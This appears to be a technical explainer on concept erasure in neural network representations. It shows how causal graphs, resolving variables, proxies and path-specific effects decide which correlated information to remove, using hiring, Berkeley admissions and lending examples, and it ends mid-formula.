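# Separating legitimate from illegitimate information when removing a concept from a model's representations

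## What concept erasure does and why correlated information is a problem

Concept erasure methods edit a machine-learning model's internal state so that nobody can read a chosen property of the input from it, while changing the rest of that state as little as possible. The property might be a job applicant's gender, or whether a prompt belongs to a test. Such properties are usually correlated with others. Gender is correlated with profession, for instance, so removing every clue to gender also removes a good deal of information about profession. How much to remove is partly a statistical question, but it depends mostly on what causes what and which of those influences people are willing to accept.

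### Representations, probes and erasers

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, then transforms that list layer by layer until it produces an output. The list at a given layer is the representation of the input, a vector that often has thousands of entries. For example, a model that screens CVs by predicting which profession each applicant suits represents every CV as a vector. A person can also label each CV, say with Z = 1 for a woman and Z = 0 for a man. A property labelled in this way is called a concept.

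Gender is not deliberately encoded in the vector, so researchers have to test whether it is there. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from the vector. If the probe does better than guessing on CVs that were not in its training data, the vector carries information about gender. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to look for syntactic categories, sentence length and many other properties in the layers of language models. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

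Erasure goes one step further. Using labelled examples, an engineer fits a function, the eraser, that takes each vector and returns an altered one from which the probe can no longer recover Z. Most current methods aim at a standard called linear guardedness: no linear predictor, whatever its weights, does better at predicting Z from the altered vectors than the best constant guess, which ignores the vectors altogether. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this demanding-sounding condition is the same as a very simple one. Writing X for the altered vector, linear guardedness holds exactly when

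E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0], or equivalently Cov(X, Z) = 0.

The women's average vector must equal the men's. This is equivalent to Cov(X, Z) being zero, because Cov(X, Z) equals the share of women multiplied by the difference between the women's average and the overall average. When the two groups' averages are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Under any convex loss (the usual kind of penalty for wrong predictions), replacing each person's vector with their group's average never makes a linear predictor worse on average. If the groups share one average, this replacement gives everyone the same vector, so the predictor must make the same guess for everyone.

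The guarantee covers only linear predictors. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) starts from the observation that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after existing methods have been applied. Its newer eraser, *Obliviator*, aims to prevent this. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no one can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail the process that generated the data.

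### Why people erase concepts

The oldest motive for concept erasure is fairness. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an early language model, computed for a set of short biographies, and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they trained a new classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, so profession prediction still differed between men and women despite linear guardedness for gender.

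Hiring software makes this problem more urgent. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is used by nearly all of the largest American companies, must face class-action claims of discrimination against women, Black applicants and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe the case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and show that the direction of gender bias varies between models. The one model from 2023 in their audit favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and still found differences of up to 12% in interview rates once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Neutralising the race and gender directions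 inside the models reduced the differences to below 2.5%. This kind of edit also doesn't require knowing in advance which group a model favours.

A hospital may want to erase a concept to protect patients' privacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share vectors of chest X-rays instead of the images, so that others can train a detector for collapsed lungs. The vectors also reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, a fact about past treatment that the recipients don't need to know.

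Researchers also erase concepts to learn whether a model relies on them. In this technique, called amnesic probing, they remove a concept and measure how much worse the model gets. When Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions instead left the error at 0.69. Inferring reliance from a rise in error is valid only if the eraser removed the concept and little else, and cruder erasers can remove more than that. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that with an older eraser, in two cases out of three, deleting random directions hurt the model more than deleting the concept did.

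Barez and colleagues also list concept erasure among the applications of interpretability to AI safety, where it might be used to remove dangerous knowledge. The stakes differ from those of a CV screener, but correlated information is a problem here too.

### Where correlation does the damage

A CV screener is a common example of this problem. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) use it in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* to point out that erasing gender can make predictions of profession less accurate, because many professions in real data are heavily skewed towards one gender.

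A two-dimensional example shows why. Let the horizontal coordinate be profession, with +1 for a nurse and −1 for an engineer, and the vertical coordinate be gender, with +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Suppose half the applicants are women, four in five women are nurses, and four in five men are engineers. The average woman is then at (0.6, 1) and the average man at (−0.6, −1), so the line joining them is slanted.

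If the engineer flattens the vertical axis, the gender coordinate is gone, but the average profession coordinate is still 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. A probe that predicts "woman" for every nurse is right four times in five, so linear guardedness fails. To achieve linear guardedness, a linear eraser has to collapse the plane along the slanted line. This leaves a single number, profession minus 0.6 times gender, which averages zero for both women and men.

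| Applicant | Profession coordinate before | Single number after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female engineer | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male engineer | −1 | −0.4 |

Female nurses and male engineers make up most of the pool. Erasure reduces the distance between them on profession from 2 to 0.8, so a little noise in the data would make the screener start to confuse them. Gender can also still be read exactly by anyone who knows the profession. Among the nurses, for example, every woman is at 0.4 and every man at 1.6. He and colleagues draw a similar picture and also object that erasure across a whole population can remove too much and too little at once.

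Even a better probe might not isolate the vertical direction. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe trained to maximize the margin between the groups will put some weight on profession even when the gender coordinate alone predicts gender perfectly. This happens if profession also separates the people closest to the boundary, because tilting the probe toward profession then widens the margin. Erasing the tilted direction mixes the two coordinates and can make a screener that ignored gender depend on it. In their experiments with text classifiers, one such eraser did more damage as the correlation grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

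*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy language in which verb and grammatical number are perfectly correlated. The verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular ("goes"). One axis of the representation encodes the verb and the other encodes its number. Deleting the number axis leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb determines the number. Removing that information requires deleting the verb axis as well, which leaves the representation empty.

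### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Calling the vertical axis "gender itself" and the horizontal one "merely correlated" takes for granted something about how the correlation came about. A causal graph makes such assumptions explicit. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, and for the CV screener a small one might look like this:

gender → profession → score

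gender → first name → score

Profession and first name are mediators here, meaning gender influences the score through them. Gender is also a common cause of both, which makes them correlated without either influencing the other. In this pool, an applicant called Anna is more likely to be a nurse, but an engineer who changes her name to Anna does not change her profession.

That change of name is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves every other mechanism alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. Gao and colleagues did this in their audit by giving each model pairs of profiles that matched in education and work history but differed in the name, so any gap in the answers comes from the name. If they had compared the men and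 women in an ordinary pool of applicants, differences in profession would also have affected the result.

A counterfactual concerns one particular case. For example, if Anna, a nurse, got a low score, would it have been higher had she been a man? To answer this with a causal model, we keep everything about her that gender does not influence, switch her gender, and work out what else changes as a result. Her name would change, and her profession might too. Whether her profession should be allowed to change is an instance of the dispute about erasure.

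Correlations can arise from different causal graphs. In the hospital data, the arrow plausibly runs from the useful information to the sensitive fact, since doctors insert chest tubes because a lung has collapsed. In the toy language of Guerner and colleagues, the preceding text is a common cause of both the verb and its number. A probe can be equally accurate in either case, so its accuracy can't be used to tell which graph applies.

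### Two instructions that sound alike

The instructions "remove everything that predicts gender" and "remove only gender itself" have the same effect when gender is unrelated to anything else in the representation, but otherwise they conflict. In the two-axis drawing, the first collapses the slanted line, while the second flattens the vertical axis and leaves gender predictable from profession four times in five. No edit avoids this choice entirely. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes, keeping the information a task needs may necessarily keep some ability to predict the concept.

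Either instruction can be reasonable. An employer who needs nurses will want the narrow one, which keeps information about profession. Someone who thinks employers kept women out of engineering may not consider that information legitimate.

Even a large dataset cannot settle which information is legitimate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows this with two lending scenarios. In the first, the best predictor of repayment adds together an applicant's financial record and the language spoken at home, which is a proxy for ethnic group. That looks like profiling. In the second, repayment depends on income alone, income differs between the groups, and the best predictor is income. The numbers are chosen so that group, repayment and best score have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios.

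Now subtract group membership from the score, as an eraser might. In the first story this leaves the financial record, which is presumably what everyone wanted. In the second it leaves income with a bonus or a deduction according to group. The arithmetic is identical and so are the data, yet the edit undoes profiling in one case and introduces different treatment for equal incomes in the other. (Some people would defend that as a correction, but they would need an argument for it that the data do not supply.)

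Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) generalized the example in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They showed that even after someone has marked which variables may acceptably carry a protected attribute's influence, no test based only on the joint distribution can in general determine whether the best predictor also lets that influence through by another route. Determining this requires assumptions drawn from knowledge of how the data arose, and people can be wrong about that.

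Following the narrow instruction therefore takes several steps before anyone edits the representation. Someone has to draw the graph, sort the routes out of Z into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and compute how much influence travels along each. These computations rely on counterfactuals, which need checking because it is not obvious what it means for Anna to have been a man with the rest of her life unchanged. Only then can someone turn the decision about routes into a statistical target, edit the representation to meet it, and test what the edit removed and what it damaged. Dangerous knowledge, awareness of being tested, sycophancy and deception require the same steps in the same order, but even drawing the graph is hard for these concepts.

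## Sorting the concept's influences into acceptable and unacceptable

Whether a concept's influence is acceptable depends on the purpose of the erasure, so the first step is to write that purpose down. An employer who erases gender from CV vectors wants a screener that treats women and men alike but can keep information about profession, so it matters a great deal how a clue to gender arose. A hospital that shares X-ray vectors wants nobody to find out which patients had a chest tube. The origin of a clue hardly matters there, because any clue to the tube reveals which patients had one.

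Once the purpose is settled, someone draws a causal graph from the concept to the representation, or to the decision that depends on it, and labels each variable in between as acceptable or unacceptable. The standard example predates all the models discussed so far.

### Berkeley admissions

In the autumn of 1973 the University of California, Berkeley considered 12,763 applicants for graduate study. It admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. As Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, recount, the statistician Peter Bickel and two co-authors looked into the gap and found that it vanished once they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments:

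| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But 51% of the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. If men and women are given the same mix of departments, the admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania calculation.

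The graph behind this analysis has two routes:

sex → department → admission

sex → admission

(Whether sex can be a node in such a graph is discussed later.) Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination or, in other words, that the direct path did not disadvantage women. The gap came through department choice, and they attributed it to biases in the wider society.

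We still have to decide whether the route through department choice is acceptable. The table would look the same whether women simply preferred other subjects, or some departments had advertised in a way that put women off, or had a reputation for treating them badly. Department choice is a mediator in each case. Whether it excuses the gap depends on facts that are not in the table, and on who should be held responsible for them.

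### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues named two kinds of variable that a concept can influence. A resolving variable is influenced in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, as Bickel's team accepted department choice. A proxy is a variable that people think should not affect the prediction. It is typically easy to observe and strongly correlated with the concept, like a first name. The graph does not determine which kind a variable is. Niki Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes the labelling as "deliberate judgment calls" that depend on the situation.

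Two definitions follow. Both concern directed paths, meaning chains of arrows that all point the same way.

- A variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if it is not itself resolving and some directed path reaches it from the concept without passing through a resolving variable.
- A variable exhibits potential proxy discrimination if it is not itself a proxy and some directed path reaches it from the concept through a proxy.

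In concept erasure, the variable to check is the edited representation or a score computed from it. In the CV screener example, with profession labelled as resolving and first name as a proxy, the score fails both criteria because the concept influences it through the name.

The discrimination is only "potential" because influences can cancel. A score exhibits no actual proxy discrimination if its distribution stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the proxy. Suppose P measures how masculine a name sounds and X counts the callbacks an applicant has had from earlier recruiters, who also read the name. If each unit of P adds β callbacks, a score based on X − βP exhibits no actual proxy discrimination, because subtracting βP removes the name's effect on X.

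Regressing callbacks on names gives a biased estimate of β, because gender influences both and the regression also picks up gender's effect on callbacks by other routes. Let gender be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the name P be gender plus noise of variance 1, and let the callback score X be gender plus P plus further noise. The true β is 1, but the regression gives 1.5. Subtracting 1.5P therefore overcorrects, and an applicant who adopts a more masculine name loses half a point for each unit increase in P. Kilbertus and colleagues warn for this reason against treating such "regressed out" features as a fair representation. Their warning also applies to any eraser that subtracts everything a label predicts when only the label's causal effect is objectionable.

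### Two defaults

Suppose the CVs also list hobbies, which gender influences and which nobody has labelled as a resolving variable or a proxy. The score then exhibits unresolved discrimination through hobbies, but not potential proxy discrimination. The two definitions reflect what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical and benevolent viewpoints. A sceptic forbids every path from the concept unless a resolving variable blocks it, while someone taking the benevolent viewpoint allows every path unless it passes through a proxy.

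The sceptical default seems right where the concept should rarely matter and people can list the few things that should matter, as in hiring for a well-defined job. If the list leaves out something useful, the screener loses some accuracy, and whoever wants the information back has to argue for it.

The benevolent default suits a concept with too many acceptable influences to list. Kilbertus and colleagues defend it by arguing that ruling out all but a few designated features can be too restrictive. Gender in a general-purpose language model is probably the clearest case, since it is relevant to pronouns, medical history, clothing and many other things the model needs to get right. The drawback is that any proxy nobody thought of stays in place.

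The defaults also give different results for a path that carries both labels. Suppose ethnic group influences home address, address influences schooling, and schooling influences the score, with address labelled as a proxy and schooling as resolving. The sceptical rule accepts this path and the benevolent rule rejects it. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, side with the sceptical rule, treating a whole path as acceptable if any mediator on it is justified. That looks too generous, because an employer could excuse almost any use of addresses by pointing to a justified mediator later on the path.

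### Why the data cannot supply the labels

Kilbertus and colleagues use the two lending scenarios described earlier, one involving income and the other profiling, to prove that observed data alone cannot in general reveal unresolved discrimination.

A is the applicant's group, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

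1. In the income scenario, group influences income and income influences repayment. An applicant with income s repays with probability σ(2s). The best score is income itself.
2. In the profiling scenario, group influences repayment directly. One group repays with probability σ(2), about 88%, and the other with probability 12%. The financial record is +1 for those who repay and −1 for those who don't, plus noise. The best score is the record plus A.

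The two scenarios would look the same to a statistician. In the profiling scenario, Bayes' rule shows that an applicant with score s repays with probability σ(2s), as in the income scenario. Within each group the scores are a mixture of two bell curves, centred on A + 1 and A − 1, and the income scenario is set up to have the same mixture. Group, repayment and score therefore have the same joint distribution in both. The remaining columns match too, because the record always equals the score minus A.

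If income is a resolving variable, the first score is free of unresolved discrimination because group affects it only through income. The second score is not, because it draws on the record and on group directly, even though the profiling data include a column with the same numbers as income.

The test would work if we could assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the arrows of the graph require it, never because influences happen to cancel. Under faithfulness, these two graphs could not produce the same distribution. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally when people design predictors. Erased representations violate faithfulness even more plainly, since an eraser works by making influences cancel.

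So an eraser fitted only on pairs of representations and concept labels cannot follow the narrow instruction except by luck, because the two scenarios would give it identical pairs and it would make identical edits. Adding the repayment outcomes would not help, since the proof also covers them.

Suppose, under the sceptical default, that profession is resolving and that gender influences another feature X both directly and through profession. Removing only the direct influence means subtracting an amount that depends on the applicant's gender. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a predictor without access to gender has no principled way to do this. In their linear example, it has to drop X altogether, which also discards the acceptable influence through profession. To keep that influence, an engineer therefore needs the gender label, or a good estimate of it, both when fitting the eraser and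 when using it.

### What the labels miss

Both definitions follow arrows forwards from the concept. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out that a good proxy need not be an effect of the concept. In their example, a regulator is checking a bank's loan software, and religion is a sensitive attribute. The religion of an applicant's parents is an excellent guide to the applicant's own, but it is a cause of the applicant's religion, so changing the applicant's religion in the graph would not change theirs.

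The second case is more awkward. The bank's software might work out from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion obviously influences which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's model has no arrow from religion to this variable, because the software infers it from old posts, and editing the "religion" field does not change what someone posted last year. The designers may not even know that their system uses this information.

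Chockler and Halpern therefore add a statistical check to the causal one. The regulator looks at applicants with the same values on the allowed inputs, such as salary, and asks whether the other inputs improve a guess about the sensitive attribute Z. The system passes if, for every combination of values common enough to test,

|P(Z | allowed inputs) − P(Z | allowed and other inputs)| < ε × (standard deviation of Z),

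where the regulator chooses the tolerance ε. The other inputs have to be tested together with the allowed ones, since information does not simply add up. Suppose that equally many women and men own pets, but that pet ownership tracks salary among men and not among women. Owning a pet then says nothing about gender by itself, yet a pet and a salary together say more than the salary alone.

Not everyone would consider parents' religion an unacceptable influence. Binkyte and colleagues hold that a correlation arising from a common cause should not count as discrimination. In their example, wealth makes people both more conservative and more employable, so an employer ends up hiring more conservatives without caring about politics. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the employer is at fault, but it is less helpful to someone editing a representation, who still has to decide whether to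 keep the information.

An allowed variable can also carry information about the concept. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, the bank may use salary and convert it into its own currency units. During the conversion it replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can then discriminate perfectly using a permitted input. A neural network might do something similar without anyone intending it, because a direction that mostly encodes profession can also encode a little gender.

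Allowing one influence can make a system that counted as fair count as unfair. Suppose that women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and a bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everybody gets a loan. If the regulator then allows gender to influence loans through salary, the test becomes whether gender matters with salary held fixed. When a woman's gender is switched but her salary stays low, her impulsivity becomes high and the bank rejects her. The influences through salary and impulsivity had cancelled each other out, and holding salary fixed leaves only the one through impulsivity. The same thing will probably happen occasionally when erasure protects one route of influence.

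Variables that deserve both labels are the hardest to sort. A home address determines the length of the commute, which an employer may care about, but it also suggests an applicant's ethnic group. In the CV example, profession is a qualification but also strongly hints at gender, partly because employers once kept women out. Such a variable can sometimes be split, for example by replacing the address with the commuting time. When it can't, a single label per variable is too coarse. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that a full treatment would need to judge every path separately, which they call tedious in practice. That need is also the reason for path-specific effects, which measure influence along chosen paths only.

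### Business necessity

The same sorting problem arises in American discrimination law. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes the law's two doctrines. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute itself in a decision. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity". This defense is roughly analogous to a resolving variable, through which the protected attribute's influence is considered acceptable.

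Courts have not always accepted a mediator as a justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case from the early 1970s, the company required a high-school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and Black applicants were less likely to have one. The graph has the same shape as Berkeley's, with race replacing sex and education replacing department. The Supreme Court ruled that business necessity did not justify the requirement.

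The scope of the defence is unsettled. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes two extremes of the debate, in which a policy counts as necessary if it raises profits, or only if the firm could not survive without it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) argues, more pessimistically, that necessity now includes almost anything that furthers a business's goals. Even a successful defence is not final, because the plaintiff may propose another policy that meets the employer's needs with less disparity. Similarly, when an engineer wants to keep a variable in the representation, it is worth asking whether a less revealing one would do.

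Lawyers also disagree about what a proxy is. Kilbertus and colleagues ask whether the proxy influences the score. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) contrasts this with a definition from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who say proxy discrimination occurs when the proxy predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic itself influences the outcome, perhaps through something nobody measured. Their definition would exclude a proxy that predicts well for an unrelated reason, however closely it tracks the group.

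Plečko and Bareinboim include business necessity in the causal analysis. They divide the gap between two groups into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through mediators, and a spurious part that comes from variables correlated with the protected attribute but not influenced by it. Society then decides which parts business necessity justifies, and the rest counts as discrimination. Unlike the definitions of Kilbertus and colleagues, this approach also requires a decision about common causes.

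In their later paper *Mind the Gap* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim add that if an influence is allowed, one must also decide how much of it is allowed. They imagine a firm whose managers used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. A program predicts these chances correctly, and the firm now hires everyone whose chance is at least one half, which means all the men and none of the women. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100, although the program added no new information about anybody. They therefore distinguish weak business necessity, under which a path may carry the disparity that already exists in the outcomes, from strong business necessity, under which it may also carry the disparity the cut-off adds.

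### Signs of a badly drawn graph

This sorting depends on the graph, and the Berkeley graph may be wrong. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that another factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Comparing men and women within a department would then be misleading. Sex and residence can be correlated among one department's applicants even if they are unrelated among applicants as a whole, so the comparison would partly be between residents and non-residents.

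Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the data, allowing for such a hidden common cause. They found that the figures are compatible with a graph that has no direct arrow from sex to admission, but this does not rule the arrow out, and they judged fairness "undecidable". A formula they reproduce, applied to the table above, places the direct effect of being a woman on admission to Department A anywhere between −84 and +80 percentage points. A missing common cause of a mediator and the outcome is probably the most common fault in these graphs, and the data seldom reveal it.

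Other faults are easier to spot. An arrow should not run from a later event to an earlier one, and Bhadane and colleagues use this rule to exclude several arrows before looking at any data. If two variables have no connection in the graph but are clearly correlated in the data, an arrow or a common cause is missing. Data collection can also create correlations. Binkyte and colleagues imagine hiring records that come mainly from trade unions, which people tend to join either because they are liberal or because they got the job. In those records, liberals look less successful than they are.

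It is also a bad sign when informed people place the same variable differently in the graph. Binkyte and colleagues treat home address as a mediator that political belief influences. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code among the variables that a protected attribute does not influence, and such a variable could not be a proxy under the definitions of Kilbertus and colleagues. Each placement may suit its own example, but researchers should check it before copying it into a new graph. Binkyte and colleagues suggest having an algorithm propose a graph from the data, then having experts in the field correct the arrows and classify the mediators.

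For each variable in the graph, the people doing this need answers to a few questions:

- Does the concept influence this variable, or is it a cause of the concept, or do the two share a cause?
- If the concept influences it, how did that come about, and would the people on the losing side accept the explanation?
- Does the stated purpose need this variable, and would a less revealing one do?
- Does it mix an acceptable influence with an unacceptable one, and is it possible to split it?
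- What else could influence both this variable and the outcome?
- Did it affect which cases ended up in the data?
- If nobody labels it, does the chosen default keep it or remove it?

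## Computing how much influence travels along each path

Once people have labelled the variables, they can work out how much influence each path carries. Suppose an employer scores applicants for a nursing post. Z is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, M measures nursing experience, P measures how feminine the wording of the CV is, and Y is the score. The employer has labelled M as resolving and P as a proxy. The variables depend on each other as follows:

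M = 2Z + U_M

P = 3Z + 0.5M + U_P

Y = 2Z + 0.5M + P

The noise terms U_M and U_P stand for everything else about an applicant that affects experience and wording. They average zero and are unrelated to gender and to each other. Gender affects the score along four paths. Because the equations are linear, the influence along each path is the product of the numbers on its arrows.

| Path | Calculation | Influence | Sceptical default | Benevolent default |
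|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z → Y | 2 | 2 | remove | keep |
| Z → M → Y | 2 × 0.5 | 1 | keep | keep |
| Z → P → Y | 3 × 1 | 3 | remove | remove |
| Z → M → P → Y | 2 × 0.5 × 1 | 1 | keep | remove |
| All paths | | 7 | remove 5, keep 2 | remove 4, keep 3 |

The totals of 5 and 4 are similar, but the defaults disagree about the direct path, which has no labelled variable on it, and about the path through both M and P, which has one of each kind.

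### Total, direct and indirect effects

Multiplying along arrows works only in linear models. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that apply to any causal model. Write Y(1) for the score an applicant would get if an intervention set Z to 1, and Y(0) for the score if it set Z to 0, with the applicant's noise terms unchanged. E[ ] stands for the average over all applicants. The total effect is

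TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 7.

In words, it is the average score if every applicant were a woman, minus the average score if every applicant were a man.

The natural direct effect covers the arrow from Z to Y alone:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0), P(0))] − E[Y(0)] = 2.

M(0) and P(0) are the experience and wording the applicant would have as a man, so the first term is a nested counterfactual, meaning a counterfactual score computed from other counterfactual values. The formula measures how much the average score would change if the employer treated a pool of men as women while their experience and wording stayed the same. Pearl sees the same idea in an American employment discrimination ruling, in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted differently had the employee been of another race or sex "and everything else had been the same".

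The natural indirect effect covers the other three paths:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1), P(1))] − E[Y(0)] = 5.

Here the employer still treats everyone as a man, but each applicant has the experience and wording of a woman.

A natural direct effect is measured with the mediators at the values they would have had at the baseline, whereas a controlled direct effect fixes them at one chosen value for everybody. Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when also taking a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient would not take aspirin without it. If aspirin is fixed as present, the drug's controlled direct effect is recovery. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the total effect is recovery. Natural direct and indirect effects add up to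 the total effect in linear models, but not necessarily in other models.

### Effects along chosen paths

The natural indirect effect is of little use for separating acceptable from unacceptable influences, because it combines them. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) criticizes it for this reason and uses path-specific effects instead. In Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, arrows on the chosen paths carry the new value of the variable they start from, and all other arrows carry the baseline value.

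The influence that the sceptical default removes travels along Z → Y and Z → P → Y. Its size is

E[Y(1, M(0), P(1, M(0)))] − E[Y(0)] = 2 + 3 = 5.

Read from the inside out, the formula starts with the experience the applicant would have as a man, M(0). The next term is how a woman with that experience would word her CV. The formula then takes the score of a woman with that experience and that wording, and subtracts the score the applicant would get as a man.

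The benevolent default removes what travels along Z → P → Y and Z → M → P → Y:

E[Y(0, M(0), P(1, M(1)))] − E[Y(0)] = 3 + 1 = 4.

In this formula, the employer sees a man with a man's experience, but the CV is worded as it would be for a woman with a woman's experience. M therefore takes two different values, which is a serious problem for estimating the effect.

### Estimating the effects from data

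Nobody can observe the score of a woman with the experience she would have had as a man. Still, ordinary data can supply the average if no hidden variable is a common cause of any two variables in the graph. With one mediator, the natural direct effect becomes

NDE = Σ_m (E[Y | Z = 1, M = m] − E[Y | Z = 0, M = m]) × Pr(M = m | Z = 0).

The calculation finds the gap between women and men at each value m of the mediator, then averages these gaps, weighting each value by how common it is among men.

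For the six Berkeley departments in the table above, with men as the baseline, the formula gives a direct effect of about 7 percentage points in women's favour. The indirect effect through department choice is about 14 points against women, and the total effect is also about 14 points against them. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total because most of women's direct advantage was in Department A, where many men but few women applied. If the formula uses the women's mix of departments instead of the men's, the direct effect is close to zero. An engineer who wants to remove a direct effect in a nonlinear model therefore has to choose a baseline, which affects how much is removed.

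Some path-specific effects are beyond the reach even of unlimited experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that this happens whenever the graph contains a "recanting witness", a variable R, different from Z, with these properties:

- Influence reaches R from Z along a chosen path.
- Influence continues from R to the outcome along a chosen path.
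- Another path from R to the outcome is not chosen.

They named it after a witness who changes the story. In the hiring example, M is a recanting witness for the influence that the benevolent default removes. The relevant part of the graph looks like this:

Z → M → P → Y (chosen)

M → Y (not chosen)

M has to take its value for a woman when it influences the wording and its value for a man when it influences the score. The calculation therefore depends on how M(0) and M(1) are related within the same person, but an experiment can show only one of the two values for each person.

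A counterexample by Avin and colleagues, in the notation used here, shows why this matters. Let M be either 0 or 1. In one population, a third of people would have M = 1 only if they were women, and two thirds only if they were men. In another, a third would have M = 1 either way, a third only if they were men, and a third never. In both populations, every experiment would show that M = 1 for two thirds of men and one third of women. Now let the wording P copy M, and let the score Y be 1 if M is 1, if P is 1 or if a fair coin lands heads. Suppose Y depends directly on the value M would take if the person were a man, while P copies the value M would take if the person were a woman. Then Y is 1 for everybody in the first population but for only five in six people in the second.

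*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states the condition in a form that is easier to check for a single mediator. The treatment must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. If the mediator is wording, experience violates this condition, because gender influences experience, and experience influences both wording and score.

The influence that the sceptical default removes has no recanting witness, since M keeps its baseline value on both of its outgoing arrows. This is a practical advantage in this graph, whatever the default's merits as a moral rule. Linear models also avoid the problem, as Avin and colleagues note. In the hiring example, the average effect depends only on the average change in M, so the benevolent figure of 4 holds as long as the equations are linear.

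Hidden common causes can do damage even in linear models. Suppose that ambition, which nobody measured, raises both experience and the score:

M = 2Z + H + U_M

Y = 2Z + 0.5M + P + H

H (ambition) and U_M are independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. Regressing the score on gender, experience and wording gives Y = Z + M + P. The regression attributes some of the influence of ambition to experience, and the coefficient on gender falls to compensate. The direct path now appears to carry 1 instead of 2, and the path through M appears to carry 2 instead of 1. The total is still 7, so checking it would not reveal the error, but someone who relied on the regression would remove 4 units and leave one unacceptable unit behind.

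The Berkeley figure of 7 points relies on the assumption that there is no such common cause, which Bhadane and colleagues did not assume in their reanalysis. If the common cause has been measured, the statistician can compute the effects separately at each of its values and average the results. Otherwise the statistician must model the hidden variable, and the answer depends on that model.

### Correcting an individual's values

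Forbidding every path gives the strictest rule. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair if its distribution would be the same had the individual belonged to another group. For an applicant with gender z and observed features x, the condition is

Pr(Ŷ(1) = y | X = x, Z = z) = Pr(Ŷ(0) = y | X = x, Z = z) for every y,

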